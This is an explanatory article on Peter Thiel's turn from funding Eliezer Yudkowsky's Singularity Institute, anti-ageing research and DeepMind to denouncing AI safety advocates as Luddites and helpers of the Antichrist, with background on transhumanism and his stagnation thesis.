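# Peter Thiel's turn from funding singularity research to denouncing AI safety

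## Who is Peter Thiel, and which movements does the story involve?

Peter Thiel is a German-American technology investor. In the 2000s he funded people who hoped to build machines smarter than humans and make them safe. He now describes some of the same people as helpers of the Antichrist, Christ's final opponent in Christian tradition.

Thiel put it most bluntly on 15 September 2025, in the first of four private lectures in San Francisco. He said that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in earlier centuries, but in this one is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and he gave "someone like Greta or Eliezer" as an example. He was referring to Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate campaigner, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned for years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The original Luddites were English workers who broke machines in the 1810s;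 Thiel uses the word for anyone who wants to slow or stop science and technology. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) had announced the series as off the record, but recordings got out. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* takes the remark from audio that the *Washington Post* obtained. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), whose reporter also had recordings, gives the Luddite line in the same words.

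In the second lecture, Thiel gave Yudkowsky a lesser role, calling him, Thunberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires" of the Antichrist, people who argue for a world government to stop science. A legionnaire need not know that he serves the Antichrist, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, takes Thiel to mean that they are naive rather than wicked.

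Thiel helped give Yudkowsky his career. *The Optimist*, a book about OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, dates Thiel's support for Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute to 2005, according to a passage quoted by Gizmodo. A year later the two men joined the inventor Ray Kurzweil in starting the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford University on the future of AI. The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since January 2013. It now campaigns for an international agreement to halt work on smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems much better. That falls well short of stopping all science, but it is also far from what a donor to something called the Singularity Institute might have expected. It is not clear whether Thiel's views or the institute's have changed more over those twenty years.

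Thiel came to the United States from Frankfurt as an infant and earned degrees in philosophy and law at Stanford, where he met René Girard, the French theorist of imitation and violence whose ideas still influence him. He co-founded the payments company PayPal in 1998 and ran it until eBay bought it in 2002 for $1.5 billion, when his stake was worth about $55 million. In 2003 he launched Palantir, a data-analysis company that works largely for armies and intelligence agencies. In August 2004 he became Facebook's first outside investor, paying $500,000 for a tenth of the company, and the next year he and two PayPal colleagues started Founders Fund, a venture capital firm. *Forbes* put his fortune at $37.7 billion in October 2026. He has been one of the most important donors on the American right. As Lichtenberg recounts, he backed Donald Trump early and funded the Senate run of JD Vance, now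 vice president, when few thought Vance was likely to win. In the lectures, Reason reports, he introduced himself as a "small-o orthodox Christian" and a "humble classical liberal".

### The ideas

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word, in 1957, for the hope that the human species could transcend itself. *What Is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998) distinguishes the view from traditional futurology and nearly all political thinking, which take human nature as given. The technologies transhumanists had in mind included drugs that sharpen memory, medicine against ageing, and "uploading", which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. Many transhumanists came to hold the pro-speed view, which is that the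 main danger is technology arriving too slowly. They reasoned that if medicine could one day end ageing, then everyone who dies of old age before that day dies because of the delay.

A singularity, in this setting, is a predicted point at which machines smarter than people make technical change too fast to foresee. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958, recalling a conversation with his late colleague John von Neumann about accelerating progress. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design one better still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His argument leaves open how long each round would take, and much of the later disagreement is about that. Vernor Vinge, whose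 1993 essay made the idea popular, expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) records that some transhumanists thought a singularity likely, while others expected no sudden change from AI at all.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second kind includes futures in which nobody dies but civilisation permanently stops developing. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 and listed the risks he thought most probable. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, ranked high on his list, as did molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom with tiny machines that might also copy themselves.

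AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Yudkowsky was one of the first to work on the research side, which he called "friendly AI". He thought that simple rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, would have deadly unintended consequences. He wanted programmers to choose starting conditions rather than write out a list of goals. From those conditions, the machine would work out what people would decide if they were better informed and better able to reflect on their own motives. Mathematicians and programmers could work on this problem without needing anything from a government. Thiel mainly attacks the policy side, which involves audits, regulators and treaties.

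Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to find how to do the most good. Some of its members decided that reducing existential risk was among the best uses of money, and the movement became a large funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, recommended nearly $10 million for MIRI in 2019 and 2020. Thiel has come to see effective altruism as a bad influence on the whole industry. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) quotes him telling an audience in Nashville that the movement's ideology "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

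### One small circle

At the turn of the century, people who took these ideas seriously tended to meet in the same few places. The most important was probably the Extropy Institute's email list, known as the extropians list. Max More, who had moved to California from Britain and changed his surname to suit his philosophy, founded the institute in 1992 with Tom Morrow. More's principles included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", a libertarian phrase for order that arises without a central planner. He later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society". In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded a second body, the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement respectable in universities. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members worldwide. Most of these details come from Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. Bostrom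 helped to lead the movement, so he is not a neutral historian of it, but he writes from first-hand experience and is frank about the movement's cranks.

Yudkowsky had no university post and no degree. According to Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, a blog post that quotes his early writing, he dropped out of school, joined the extropians list and found its members under-ambitious because he wanted the singularity at once. Bostrom came from academic philosophy and was teaching at Yale in 2001. Both men wanted the technology and worried about it, which was normal in this circle. Eric Drexler made the case for nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), and in the same year he founded an institute to prepare the world for it and work towards its safe use. Bostrom argued that slowing or reversing ageing was morally urgent, and he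 also wrote the catalogue of ways humanity might end. In 2005 he summed up the transhumanist agenda as making enhancements "safely available to all persons".

Yudkowsky has written about how he held the two wishes together himself. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a childhood in which the good side and the bad side were easy to tell apart. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a hundred years earlier, it would have banned the car to protect saddle-makers. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle, a science-fiction writer who defended technology against the environmental pessimists of the 1960s and 1970s. To him, the good side was the scientists and engineers who had raised everyone's standard of living, and the bad side was the sort of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines. He especially disliked anyone who said that technology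 has risks as well as benefits. He thought such people either wanted easy applause or secretly hoped to regulate technology out of existence, which is very nearly what Thiel now thinks of Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky first noticed that the survival of intelligent life was at stake in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts were saying that defence against hostile nanomachines would be easy, and some talked of unbreakable walls of diamond. Yudkowsky replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had beaten defence since 1945. He was already planning to build AI as fast as possible, and the danger gave him a new reason to go "full steam ahead on AI", because he believed AI had to arrive before nanotechnology did.

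He told this story ten years afterwards, as an example of how a clever person can take in an alarming fact and change almost nothing, and he may have tidied it for the purpose. It does fit what he did at the time. When he founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, its stated purpose was to accelerate AI. Nor had he become a friend of regulators by 2008. In the same essay Yudkowsky cites an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000. (One reader objected that the estimate leaves out all the worthless remedies that nobody brings to market because they would never pass.)

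People in this circle were quarreling about the state before Thiel's first gift. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", urging people to give up developing AI, nanotechnology and genetics because of the dangers. Several writers answered that bans were unrealistic, would deprive the world of great benefits, and might raise the risk by driving the work underground or into less hesitant countries. Transhumanists who wanted safety seldom wanted anyone to stop developing these technologies, but some wanted government to do more. James Hughes, a sociologist who became secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, complained around 2002 in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that the movement's American libertarians had no good answer to worries about the safety and fairness of new inventions. He thought those worries lay behind a "growing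 Luddite movement" and were a reason to regulate technology for safety and see that everyone could get it.

Thiel was an unusual addition to this group. Bostrom remarked in 2005 that people rarely combined transhumanism with cultural conservatism, and he could not tell whether the two were incompatible or nobody had seriously tried to combine them. That same year, Thiel, a Christian who had co-founded a conservative newspaper as a student, began funding Yudkowsky's work.

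### Dates

- 2000: Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- 2002: eBay buys PayPal. Bostrom publishes his definition of existential risk.
- 2005: Thiel begins to fund the Singularity Institute.
- 2006: The first Singularity Summit takes place at Stanford.
- January 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- 2023: MIRI turns towards policy and public communication. Thiel begins to call the AI safety circle Luddite.
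- September and October 2025: Thiel lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. On 16 September, the day after the first lecture, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- January and March 2026: Thiel takes the lectures to Paris and then to Rome.
- July 2026: Lichtenberg reports on a second essay about the Antichrist by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in the religious journal *First Things*.
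- September and October 2026: Thiel lectures in Nashville, on four Monday evenings in a row by the count of Motycka, in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*.

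## What did Thiel fund from 2005 to 2015, and what did he hope for?

According to Frank's *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), Thiel first met Yudkowsky in 2005 at a dinner of the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology group. Yudkowsky invited Thiel to speak at the first Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute had moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area that February and was still very small. Over the next ten years, by its own count, it received more than $1.6 million from Thiel's foundation. Thiel also funded research against ageing and a few projects that almost nobody else would fund.

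### The Singularity Institute and its Summits

According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Thiel's first gift matched other people's donations to the institute, up to $100,000, between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. The institute raised enough to claim the full amount. Thiel joined its board of advisers on 13 February 2006.

Thiel seems to have put up half the money for a bigger drive in May 2007. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described a $400,000 matching challenge "backed by" Thiel, which makes it sound as though he had put up the whole sum. But *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a post on the longevity research blog Fight Aging!, quotes the announcement, in which a donor who is evidently Thiel pledges $200,000. He offered another $50,000 if the public matched half of the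 challenge within 45 days. He called the ideas of a singularity and of friendly AI "powerful, but more importantly, relevant now".

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation, his private charity, with $1,627,000 in total. MIRI's figures for recent donors include any matching funds their gifts attracted, and its figures for past donors may too, so Thiel himself may have given somewhat less. The list credits Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, with $4,447 more than Thiel's foundation, and Open Philanthropy with $15.9 million, nearly ten times as much.

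Thiel's money mattered far more at the time than that ranking suggests. Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the institute's staff in February of that year and published his notes. The staff estimated their income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel had given $250,000, between a third and a half. Yudkowsky's salary was $80,000, and some research fellows worked for room, board and $1,500 a month.

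Thiel's name was also useful to the institute. When Karnofsky objected that few impressive people openly endorsed its mission, the staff answered that its two most prominent endorsers were probably Thiel and Tallinn. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel and was not much moved. He accepted that hostile AI could wipe out humanity, but doubted that this team had the right approach and wanted to see an achievement that outsiders would recognise.

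The institute presented itself to the public through the Singularity Summits, held annually from 2006 to 2012. The programmes list Thiel as a speaker in 2006, 2007, 2009 and 2011. The organisers' notice for the first, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, has him speaking alongside Bostrom, Drexler, More, Yudkowsky, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the novelist Cory Doctorow. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007) names him as master of ceremonies as well as a speaker. Ronald Bailey, who interviewed him between sessions that year for Reason's *Technology Is at the Center* (2008), had first met him at the opening party, held for perhaps a hundred guests at Thiel's townhouse. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and turned to mathematical research.

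Thiel also backed people around the institute. Its president, Michael Vassar, left in 2012 to start MetaMed, which sold personalised reviews of the medical literature to rich patients. Thiel invested $500,000, and Vassar told Frank that he hoped to make Thiel regret not investing more. Thiel also funded Leverage Research, a non-profit with a plan of nearly 300 steps for improving the world.

Leverage Research helped to organise the early Effective Altruism Summits, and Thiel may have spoken at the one in 2013, though one speech would not make him a member of the movement. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, wrote in 2021 that Thiel had once given the keynote at an effective altruism conference, and other writers say it was the 2013 meeting. This is plausible given whom he was funding, but the evidence is thinner than it is for the Singularity Summits.

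He kept giving money to the institute until 2015. A speaker's biography for the 2014–15 season at SMU, a university in Dallas, describes him as funding "the artificial intelligence research of the Singularity Institute", although the institute had dropped that name almost two years earlier.

### Ageing, the sea and the freezer

Thiel made his largest single pledge of these years in September 2006, when he promised $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, a charity for ageing research co-founded by the English researcher Aubrey de Grey. De Grey thought of ageing as accumulated damage that medicine could repair piece by piece. He called his programme SENS, for "Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence". In the foundation's press release, *PayPal Founder pledges $3.5 Million to antiaging research* (2006), Thiel said he expected the work to give many people then alive "radically longer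 and healthier lives".

Thiel pledged up to $3.5 million for anti-aging research, but most of it depended on other people's donations. According to Fight Aging!'s *Peter Thiel Gives Us All a $6 Million Challenge*, he would pay $500,000 outright over three years and add 50 cents to every dollar that others gave for SENS research before the end of 2009, up to $3 million. The foundation therefore had to raise $6 million elsewhere to collect the full amount. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006) treated the whole sum as settled.

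In 2009 the SENS work moved to its own foundation, and Thiel kept funding it. SENS Foundation's *Annual Report 2011* (2011) thanks the Thiel Foundation for "substantial and continued funding" without giving a sum. SENS Research Foundation's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) lists the Thiel Foundation among its original funders and records a further $1 million in December 2016, just after this period. Thiel was never its only large backer. Fight Aging!'s *SENS Research Foundation 2014 Annual Report* reproduces accounts showing that a settlement of the de Grey family trust brought in $13.1 million in 2012. All other supporters gave about $1.7 million in total in 2013.

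The research was more sober than de Grey's press coverage. One project dealt with mitochondria, the parts of a cell that turn food into usable energy. Mitochondria have a small set of their own genes, which are often damaged and poorly repaired. Thirteen proteins that the cell needs to produce energy depend on those genes. SENS researchers tried to put spare copies in the cell's nucleus, where DNA is better protected, and they reported in a 2016 paper that copies of two genes had worked in cells that lacked working originals. This was real progress, but many other repairs remained on the list, and the work was still far from a treatment.

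Thiel also funded Cynthia Kenyon, a biologist known for showing that a change in one gene can double the lifespan of a roundworm. In 2011 his foundation set up Breakout Labs, which made grants of up to $350,000 to young science companies whose ideas were too early or too odd for ordinary investors. By the time of a profile in Fortune (2014), it had backed 19 companies in two years, not all of which were working on ageing.

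Between 2008 and 2011, Thiel gave about $1.25 million to the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to found self-governing communities on the open ocean. He has said he signed up with Alcor, an Arizona organisation that freezes the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

These causes had overlapping supporters. The blog Fight Aging! called the Singularity Institute "probably the closest thing to a friendly competitor" to the Methuselah Foundation, because they shared major donors and volunteers. In December 2010 Thiel brought eight such groups together in San Francisco and asked other rich people to fund them. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reports his response to the complaint that such causes were weird. He said people will always see something as weird if nobody has done it before.

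### How the Summits led to DeepMind

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg came from London to speak at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco. That year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to build general artificial intelligence, and they needed an investor who would take that goal seriously. By Hassabis's account, he got himself invited to a party at Thiel's house and, knowing that everyone else there would be pitching, talked about chess. Both men had been strong junior players. Hassabis suggested that the game stays interesting because the bishop and the knight are worth about the same but move so differently. Thiel invited him back the next day to explain his business.

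Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm, then invested about £1.4 million in DeepMind, most of its first round. Luke Nosek, a colleague from PayPal who also gave money to the Singularity Institute, joined DeepMind's board. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

Thiel says he also brokered a meeting between Hassabis and Elon Musk, another PayPal veteran, which he described to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025. In his account, Hassabis told Musk that he was working on the most important project in the world, a superhuman AI. Musk answered that his own project was more important, because he was going to make humans an interplanetary species. Hassabis replied that the AI would be able to follow him to Mars, and Musk went quiet. Thiel told this story thirteen years after the meeting, to make a point about Musk's loss of faith in Mars, but Maureen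 Dowd had reported much the same exchange in *Vanity Fair* in 2017, so the outline is probably right. Musk invested in DeepMind and later became one of the loudest people warning about AI.

A charity that existed to make AI safe had introduced Thiel to DeepMind, a company trying to build it. Hardly anyone in the circle thought this strange at the time. Tallinn invested in DeepMind too, and Legg worried a good deal about the risks.

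### "Hit the accelerator"

Thiel gave his fullest account of his motives in the Reason interview. When he gave money, he looked for causes that would benefit everyone but that no market would pay for, because the benefits were too thinly spread or too far off. He had in mind work that would take twenty to forty years, which was too long for a company, and that was too unconventional for a government or a university. He called the Singularity Institute "a great example" and gave life extension as another. In MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), he said he wanted AI to be "friendly to humans rather than hostile", admired what the institute did "on a shoestring budget", and was looking for places where a small amount of money could make a big difference.

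He was much less sure about the singularity itself. When Bailey asked whether he was betting on one, Thiel declined to give a probability, since no one can run the experiment twice. He still thought it deserved attention. He said nobody in 1900 could have put a number on the chance of a communist revolution, but people would have done well to worry about it. He could also imagine AI being "deferred by centuries" if computer chips stopped improving.

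Then Bailey asked about Bill Joy's call to give up AI and other dangerous technologies. Thiel called it "not even wrong". He said the technologies were dangerous, but that while decent people in free countries might be persuaded to give them up, the Chinese military and terrorist groups would not be. A partial ban would therefore leave the technologies to the worst people, and a complete one would need a "totalitarian world-state" to enforce it. He concluded that free countries should "hit the accelerator really hard", and that regulation and a disapproving culture stood in the way.

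That answer already contains nearly all of Thiel's later complaint against AI safety, eighteen years before the lectures in San Francisco. In 2007, though, he was aiming it at Joy while funding the Singularity Institute. He could do both without contradiction because the institute wanted careful people to reach powerful AI first, not for everyone to stop. That aim fits well with an argument about virtuous developers and evil ones. Thiel also allowed for some caution, which is largely missing from his later talk. He said people had "real choices" to make about which technologies to foster and "which ones we should be more ...".

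It is less clear how closely Thiel attended to what the institute meant by safety. His biography at Cato Unbound, the online journal of a libertarian think tank, says the Singularity Institute "promotes the development of artificial intelligence" and doesn't mention friendliness, though someone else may have written that line. The description had some basis, since from 2007 the institute told the tax authorities that its purpose was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI. A donor could have read that mainly as a plan to build AI.

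Thiel expected to live to between 100 and 120 and said that government interference was holding back anti-ageing medicine. He was scornful of Leon Kass, the former chairman of President Bush's bioethics council, who thought seventy years was enough. Thiel said that people find the idea of living to 200 weird but don't object to curing a particular cancer, even though cures like that are how people would come to live that long. When Bailey asked if he was a transhumanist, Thiel said he disliked the label because it suggests that "we should run away from being human". He said "I think the purpose of life is life" and did not accept that ageing and death are what make people human.

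### The essays of 2008 and 2009

Thiel published two long essays soon afterwards. "The Optimistic Thought Experiment" came out early in 2008 in *Policy Review*, a journal of the Hoover Institution. In *Peter Thiel's Optimistic Thought Experiment*, Casnocha (2008), an admiring entrepreneur, describes reading the 10,000-word essay twice and still not seeing how the parts about financial bubbles fitted with the parts about globalisation.

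The central idea is that investors should consider only the future in which the world comes together peacefully and grows rich, and buy whatever would be valuable in it, even if that future is unlikely. The alternatives are anarchy and tyranny, in which no investment would pay off. The Foresight Institute's *Peter Thiel on technology and globalization* highlights a passage that places the good outcome on a "straight and narrow path" between these two. Bubbles then look less foolish, because people who overpay for internet shares may be betting, in a confused way, on the only future in which shares would be worth anything.

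This reasoning does not show that the good outcome will happen. Thiel himself warned readers that thought experiments are "notoriously misleading" and that no evidence can refute them, in a passage reproduced in Biostasis' *Peter Thiel*, a post on a cryonics site. But the reasoning helps to explain his giving. If a fortune is worth something only in the futures where civilisation survives, it makes sense to spend a few hundred thousand dollars on making survival likelier, though Thiel does not explicitly draw that conclusion. The essay is also full of biblical talk of apocalypse, so the religious strain in his thinking predates the lectures.

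"The Education of a Libertarian", which he wrote for Cato Unbound in 2009, is angrier. Frank quotes its most famous sentence: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Thiel had given up on winning elections. He described a "deadly race" between politics and technology, and looked to cyberspace, outer space and settlements at sea as places where free people could escape politics altogether. Near the start, he said he opposed confiscatory taxes, totalitarian government and the belief that death is inevitable for everyone.

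Together the two essays suggest that Thiel valued the technology partly for political reasons. Like other transhumanists, he wanted longer lives and cleverer minds for their own sake, but he also wanted to escape the control of the state. He had seen PayPal in a similar way, and told Reason approvingly that technologies like it had helped to weaken the nation-state.

### The stagnation thesis

At the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009, Thiel asked for a show of hands on what worried the audience. A correspondent for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, estimated that about a tenth of the room feared that robots would kill everyone, 15 per cent feared a totalitarian state armed with new technology, and 30 per cent feared runaway biotechnology. Another 30 per cent raised their hands for Thiel's last option, that the singularity would take too long to happen,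 with a lot of laughter and applause. Thiel then argued seriously that this might be the most dangerous case of all.

That is very different from what he had told Bailey two years before, when he spoke of technologies "accelerating very quickly". In a short interview with *Wired* that Biostasis quotes, he seems halfway between the two positions. He still describes the recent past as accelerating progress, from horses to rockets to the internet, but he warns that "it's not automatic that that continues". By 2011 he had decided that it had already stopped in most fields. He had wanted people to go faster even when he thought progress was quick, and he wanted it more urgently once he thought progress was slow.

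Thiel makes his full case in "The End of the Future", which he published in *National Review* in October 2011. He argues that progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. Newsweek's *The Pessimistic Billionaire* called the essay "darkly powerful".

Thiel starts with speed, because it is the easiest thing to measure. For centuries people travelled faster, from sailing ships to railways to cars to jets. Then in 2003 the airlines retired Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and nothing replaced it. Top passenger speeds fell, and airport security made journeys even longer.

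Thiel also saw a slowdown in energy. In 1974 President Nixon promised that America would need no foreign energy by 1980, while in 2011 President Obama hoped only to cut oil imports by a third by the early 2020s. Oil cost more, even adjusted for inflation, than in the crisis of 1979 and 1980, and Thiel thought "clean technology" had mostly come to mean energy that people could not afford. He found a similar slowdown in farming, where grain yields rose by 126 per cent between 1950 and 1980 but by only 47 per cent over the next three decades.

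In medicine, Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971 and expected to win it within a few years. Forty years later, Thiel wrote, no politician would dare to promise the same for Alzheimer's disease, although nearly a third of 85-year-olds had some form of dementia. Life expectancy was still rising, but more slowly. By his figures, American men gained 4.7 years between 1970 and 1990 and 3.8 years between 1990 and 2010.

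Computing was the major exception, and Thiel granted that it had progressed enormously. But he thought its progress had misled people about everything else. In his view, specialists vouch for their own fields, hardly anyone can judge science as a whole, and the public sees a better phone every year and assumes that science in general is doing well.

Thiel used wages to check whether progress had slowed. If technology had been transforming the economy, he reasoned, ordinary people should have become much richer, as they did between 1945 and 1973. Since then, the typical American worker's pay had barely kept ahead of prices. He admitted that technology and wages don't have to move together, but he took this as a sign that the progress was in fact missing and that experts had not just overlooked it. He also connected the lack of progress to the 2008 crash, arguing that people had borrowed against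 growth that never came.

Thiel blamed the slowdown on regulation and, even more, on a change in the culture. He wrote that the hippies took over the country in the summer of 1969, when Woodstock opened less than a month after the first moon landing. He also thought slow growth was dangerous. Without growth, he argued, one group can gain only if another loses, so politicians can't find compromises that leave everyone better off, and politics turns nasty.

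Virginia Postrel, a former editor of *Reason* and a critic of regulators, made the most interesting objection. In *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future*, she criticizes the view, shared by Thiel and the novelist Neal Stephenson, that only huge physical objects count as progress. Stephenson had talked as though the internet distracted inventors from building things like the Hoover Dam. Postrel replies by citing an early observer of the computer, who correctly predicted that it would create new wants as well as satisfy old ones, in ways nobody could foresee. If we judge the present by what people wanted in 1960, we will notice the lack of flying cars but overlook progress that people then did not know to want.

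Economists similarly point out that national statistics record what people pay, so a free encyclopaedia or map adds almost nothing to them, however useful it is.

Thiel answered that he had never denied the value of computers, but he did not think they were enough. A Founders Fund manifesto, which he did not mainly write, made the complaint in a famous line: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." Thiel himself argued that a social network could be an excellent business and employ a few thousand people without improving a whole country's living standards. If the hidden benefits were so large, he thought, they should have shown up by now in pay or shorter hours. In a 2012 public debate with Google's Eric Schmidt, he asked why Google was holding tens of billions of dollars in cash if there was so much worth inventing.

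Thiel is right that American productivity growth slowed after 1973, and several economists with no interest in singularities have said so. One of them, Tyler Cowen, had just published a short book called *The Great Stagnation* when he spoke at the same Summit as Thiel in 2011. Thiel's individual examples are weaker. Concorde was a subsidised luxury that burned a great deal of fuel, and its end is better evidence that supersonic flight was expensive than that engineers had lost their nerve. Wages can stay flat because owners keep the gains, or because health insurance absorbs them. Within a decade, new drilling methods undercut the oil example by making the United States a net exporter of energy. Even if progress did slow, it does not follow that regulators and hippies slowed it. The easy discoveries may have come first. Growth was slow for most of human history, so the fast growth of the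 mid-twentieth century may be what needs explaining.

The thesis matters to Thiel's view of AI because it changes the balance of risks. A person who expects machines to advance rapidly will worry mostly about losing control of them, while a person who thinks that nearly everything has stalled will see AI as one of the few remaining sources of progress and want a very good reason before letting anyone slow it down. Thiel continued to entertain both ideas for some years. In 2012 he devoted part of his Stanford course on start-ups to general AI, which readers of Yudkowsky's website LessWrong examined in *Peter Thiel's AGI discussion in his startups class*. Slowing innovation and artificial intelligence were still two of his four main subjects in his May 2016 interview for Conversations with Bill Kristol (2016).

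### Small sums from a large fortune

One way to judge how strongly Thiel believed in this is to compare his gifts with what else he was doing with his money at the time.

| Recipient | Sum | When |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $500,000, for about a tenth of the company | 2004 |
| Singularity Institute / MIRI | $1,627,000 in total | 2006 to 2015 |
| Methuselah Foundation | $500,000, plus up to $3 million in matching funds | pledged 2006 |
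| Seasteading Institute | about $1.25 million | 2008 to 2011 |
| SpaceX, through Founders Fund | $20 million | 2008 |
| DeepMind, through Founders Fund | about £1.4 million | around 2011 |
| Thiel Fellowship, for people under 20 who skip or leave college | about $2 million for each yearly class | from 2011 |
| MetaMed | $500,000 | around 2012 |

By 2014, according to Fortune, the Facebook investment alone had brought Thiel more than $1 billion in cash, and he still held shares worth $200 million. His donations to the Singularity Institute totalled about a sixth of one per cent of that billion. A single class of Thiel Fellows cost more than he gave the institute in ten years. He also gave more, $2.6 million, to one political committee supporting Ron Paul's 2012 presidential campaign. His firm's first investment in DeepMind was larger than his foundation's total contribution to the institute,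 though much of a venture fund's money belongs to other people and the firm expected to make a profit.

The comparison is a little unfair to the early gifts, because in 2006 Thiel's Facebook money was only on paper. The Methuselah pledge was a serious one, since it would have taken more than 6 per cent of what he had made from PayPal if others had raised enough to claim all of it. The $100,000 for the Singularity Institute that same winter was less than 0.2 per cent. Judging by the money alone, he cared more about ageing than about AI.

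Besides giving money, Thiel appeared at four Summits, hosted their guests at his house, and lent his name to an institute that most computer scientists ignored. In those years, talk of superhuman machines could make a hedge fund manager look silly to his clients. His willingness to risk that is better evidence than his donations that he took the subject seriously.

It is still not evidence that he shared Yudkowsky's beliefs. Yudkowsky thought that hostile AI was the likely result if nobody solved the problem in time. Thiel would not put a probability on the singularity, and by 2009 he was more afraid that it would come late. He repeatedly said that the institute had very clever people working on an important problem, that nobody else would fund them, and that a little money would help them a lot. Venture capitalists say the same about most of the companies they back, even though they expect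 most of them to fail.

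## Did the Singularity Institute change, or did Thiel?

Thiel says the institute stopped being what he had paid for. He gave this explanation in January 2023 at the Oxford Union, a student debating society, about twenty minutes into a talk on technological stagnation. The blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the passage from the video.

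In Thiel's telling, the people working on AI "circa 2003" were hopeful. They knew that a machine as clever as any human could be dangerous and expected to work hard to make it "friendly", but they did not yet have the misgivings about AI that others had about biotechnology or nuclear power. The Singularity Institute wanted faster progress. By 2015, he had caught up with many of these people again, and they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. The project had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", a reference to the annual festival in the Nevada desert. He sensed that it had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite". In April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post about helping humanity "die with dignity", which Thiel felt confirmed his suspicion.

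Thiel seems to have tried out the attack on the post ten weeks before his Oxford speech, at a conference on academic freedom where Stanford (2022) listed him for a talk called "The End of the Future". Much of the speech was familiar by the time he gave it at Oxford. An existential-risk researcher, replying in *There’s no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023), had heard Thiel talk about campus conformity many times and paid attention only because Thiel was now criticising the researcher's own field.

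Thiel's dates are imprecise, since he did not meet Yudkowsky until 2005. His remark about friendliness is a bigger problem, because if the institute was already working hard to make AI friendly, it already thought unfriendly AI was a serious possibility. Thiel is describing a change in emphasis, in which people once wanted speed and added that they should "be a little bit careful", and later wanted mostly care.

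His word "Luddite" also covers three separate opinions: that AI is dangerous, that there is little hope of finding a technical way to make it safe, and that people should stop building it. People often hold all three, but Shane Legg believed AI was dangerous and still co-founded DeepMind to build it. The institute adopted these opinions at very different times, and Thiel funded it for only part of that history.

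### What the institute said it was for

Timelines collects the main purpose that the Singularity Institute stated in its annual tax filings. From 2000 to 2006 that purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky did found the institute to hasten AI, as Thiel remembers, but its stated purpose included the word "friendly" from the first year.

Yudkowsky probably meant less by it at the start than he did later. On 1 January 2000 he published "The Plan to Singularity", and by September he had marked large parts of it obsolete. Some time in the next three years he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, which changed the case for hurrying. If a sufficiently clever machine will be good without anyone's help, the sooner it arrives the better. But if it won't, a machine that arrives before someone has solved the problem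 of its goals is a disaster.

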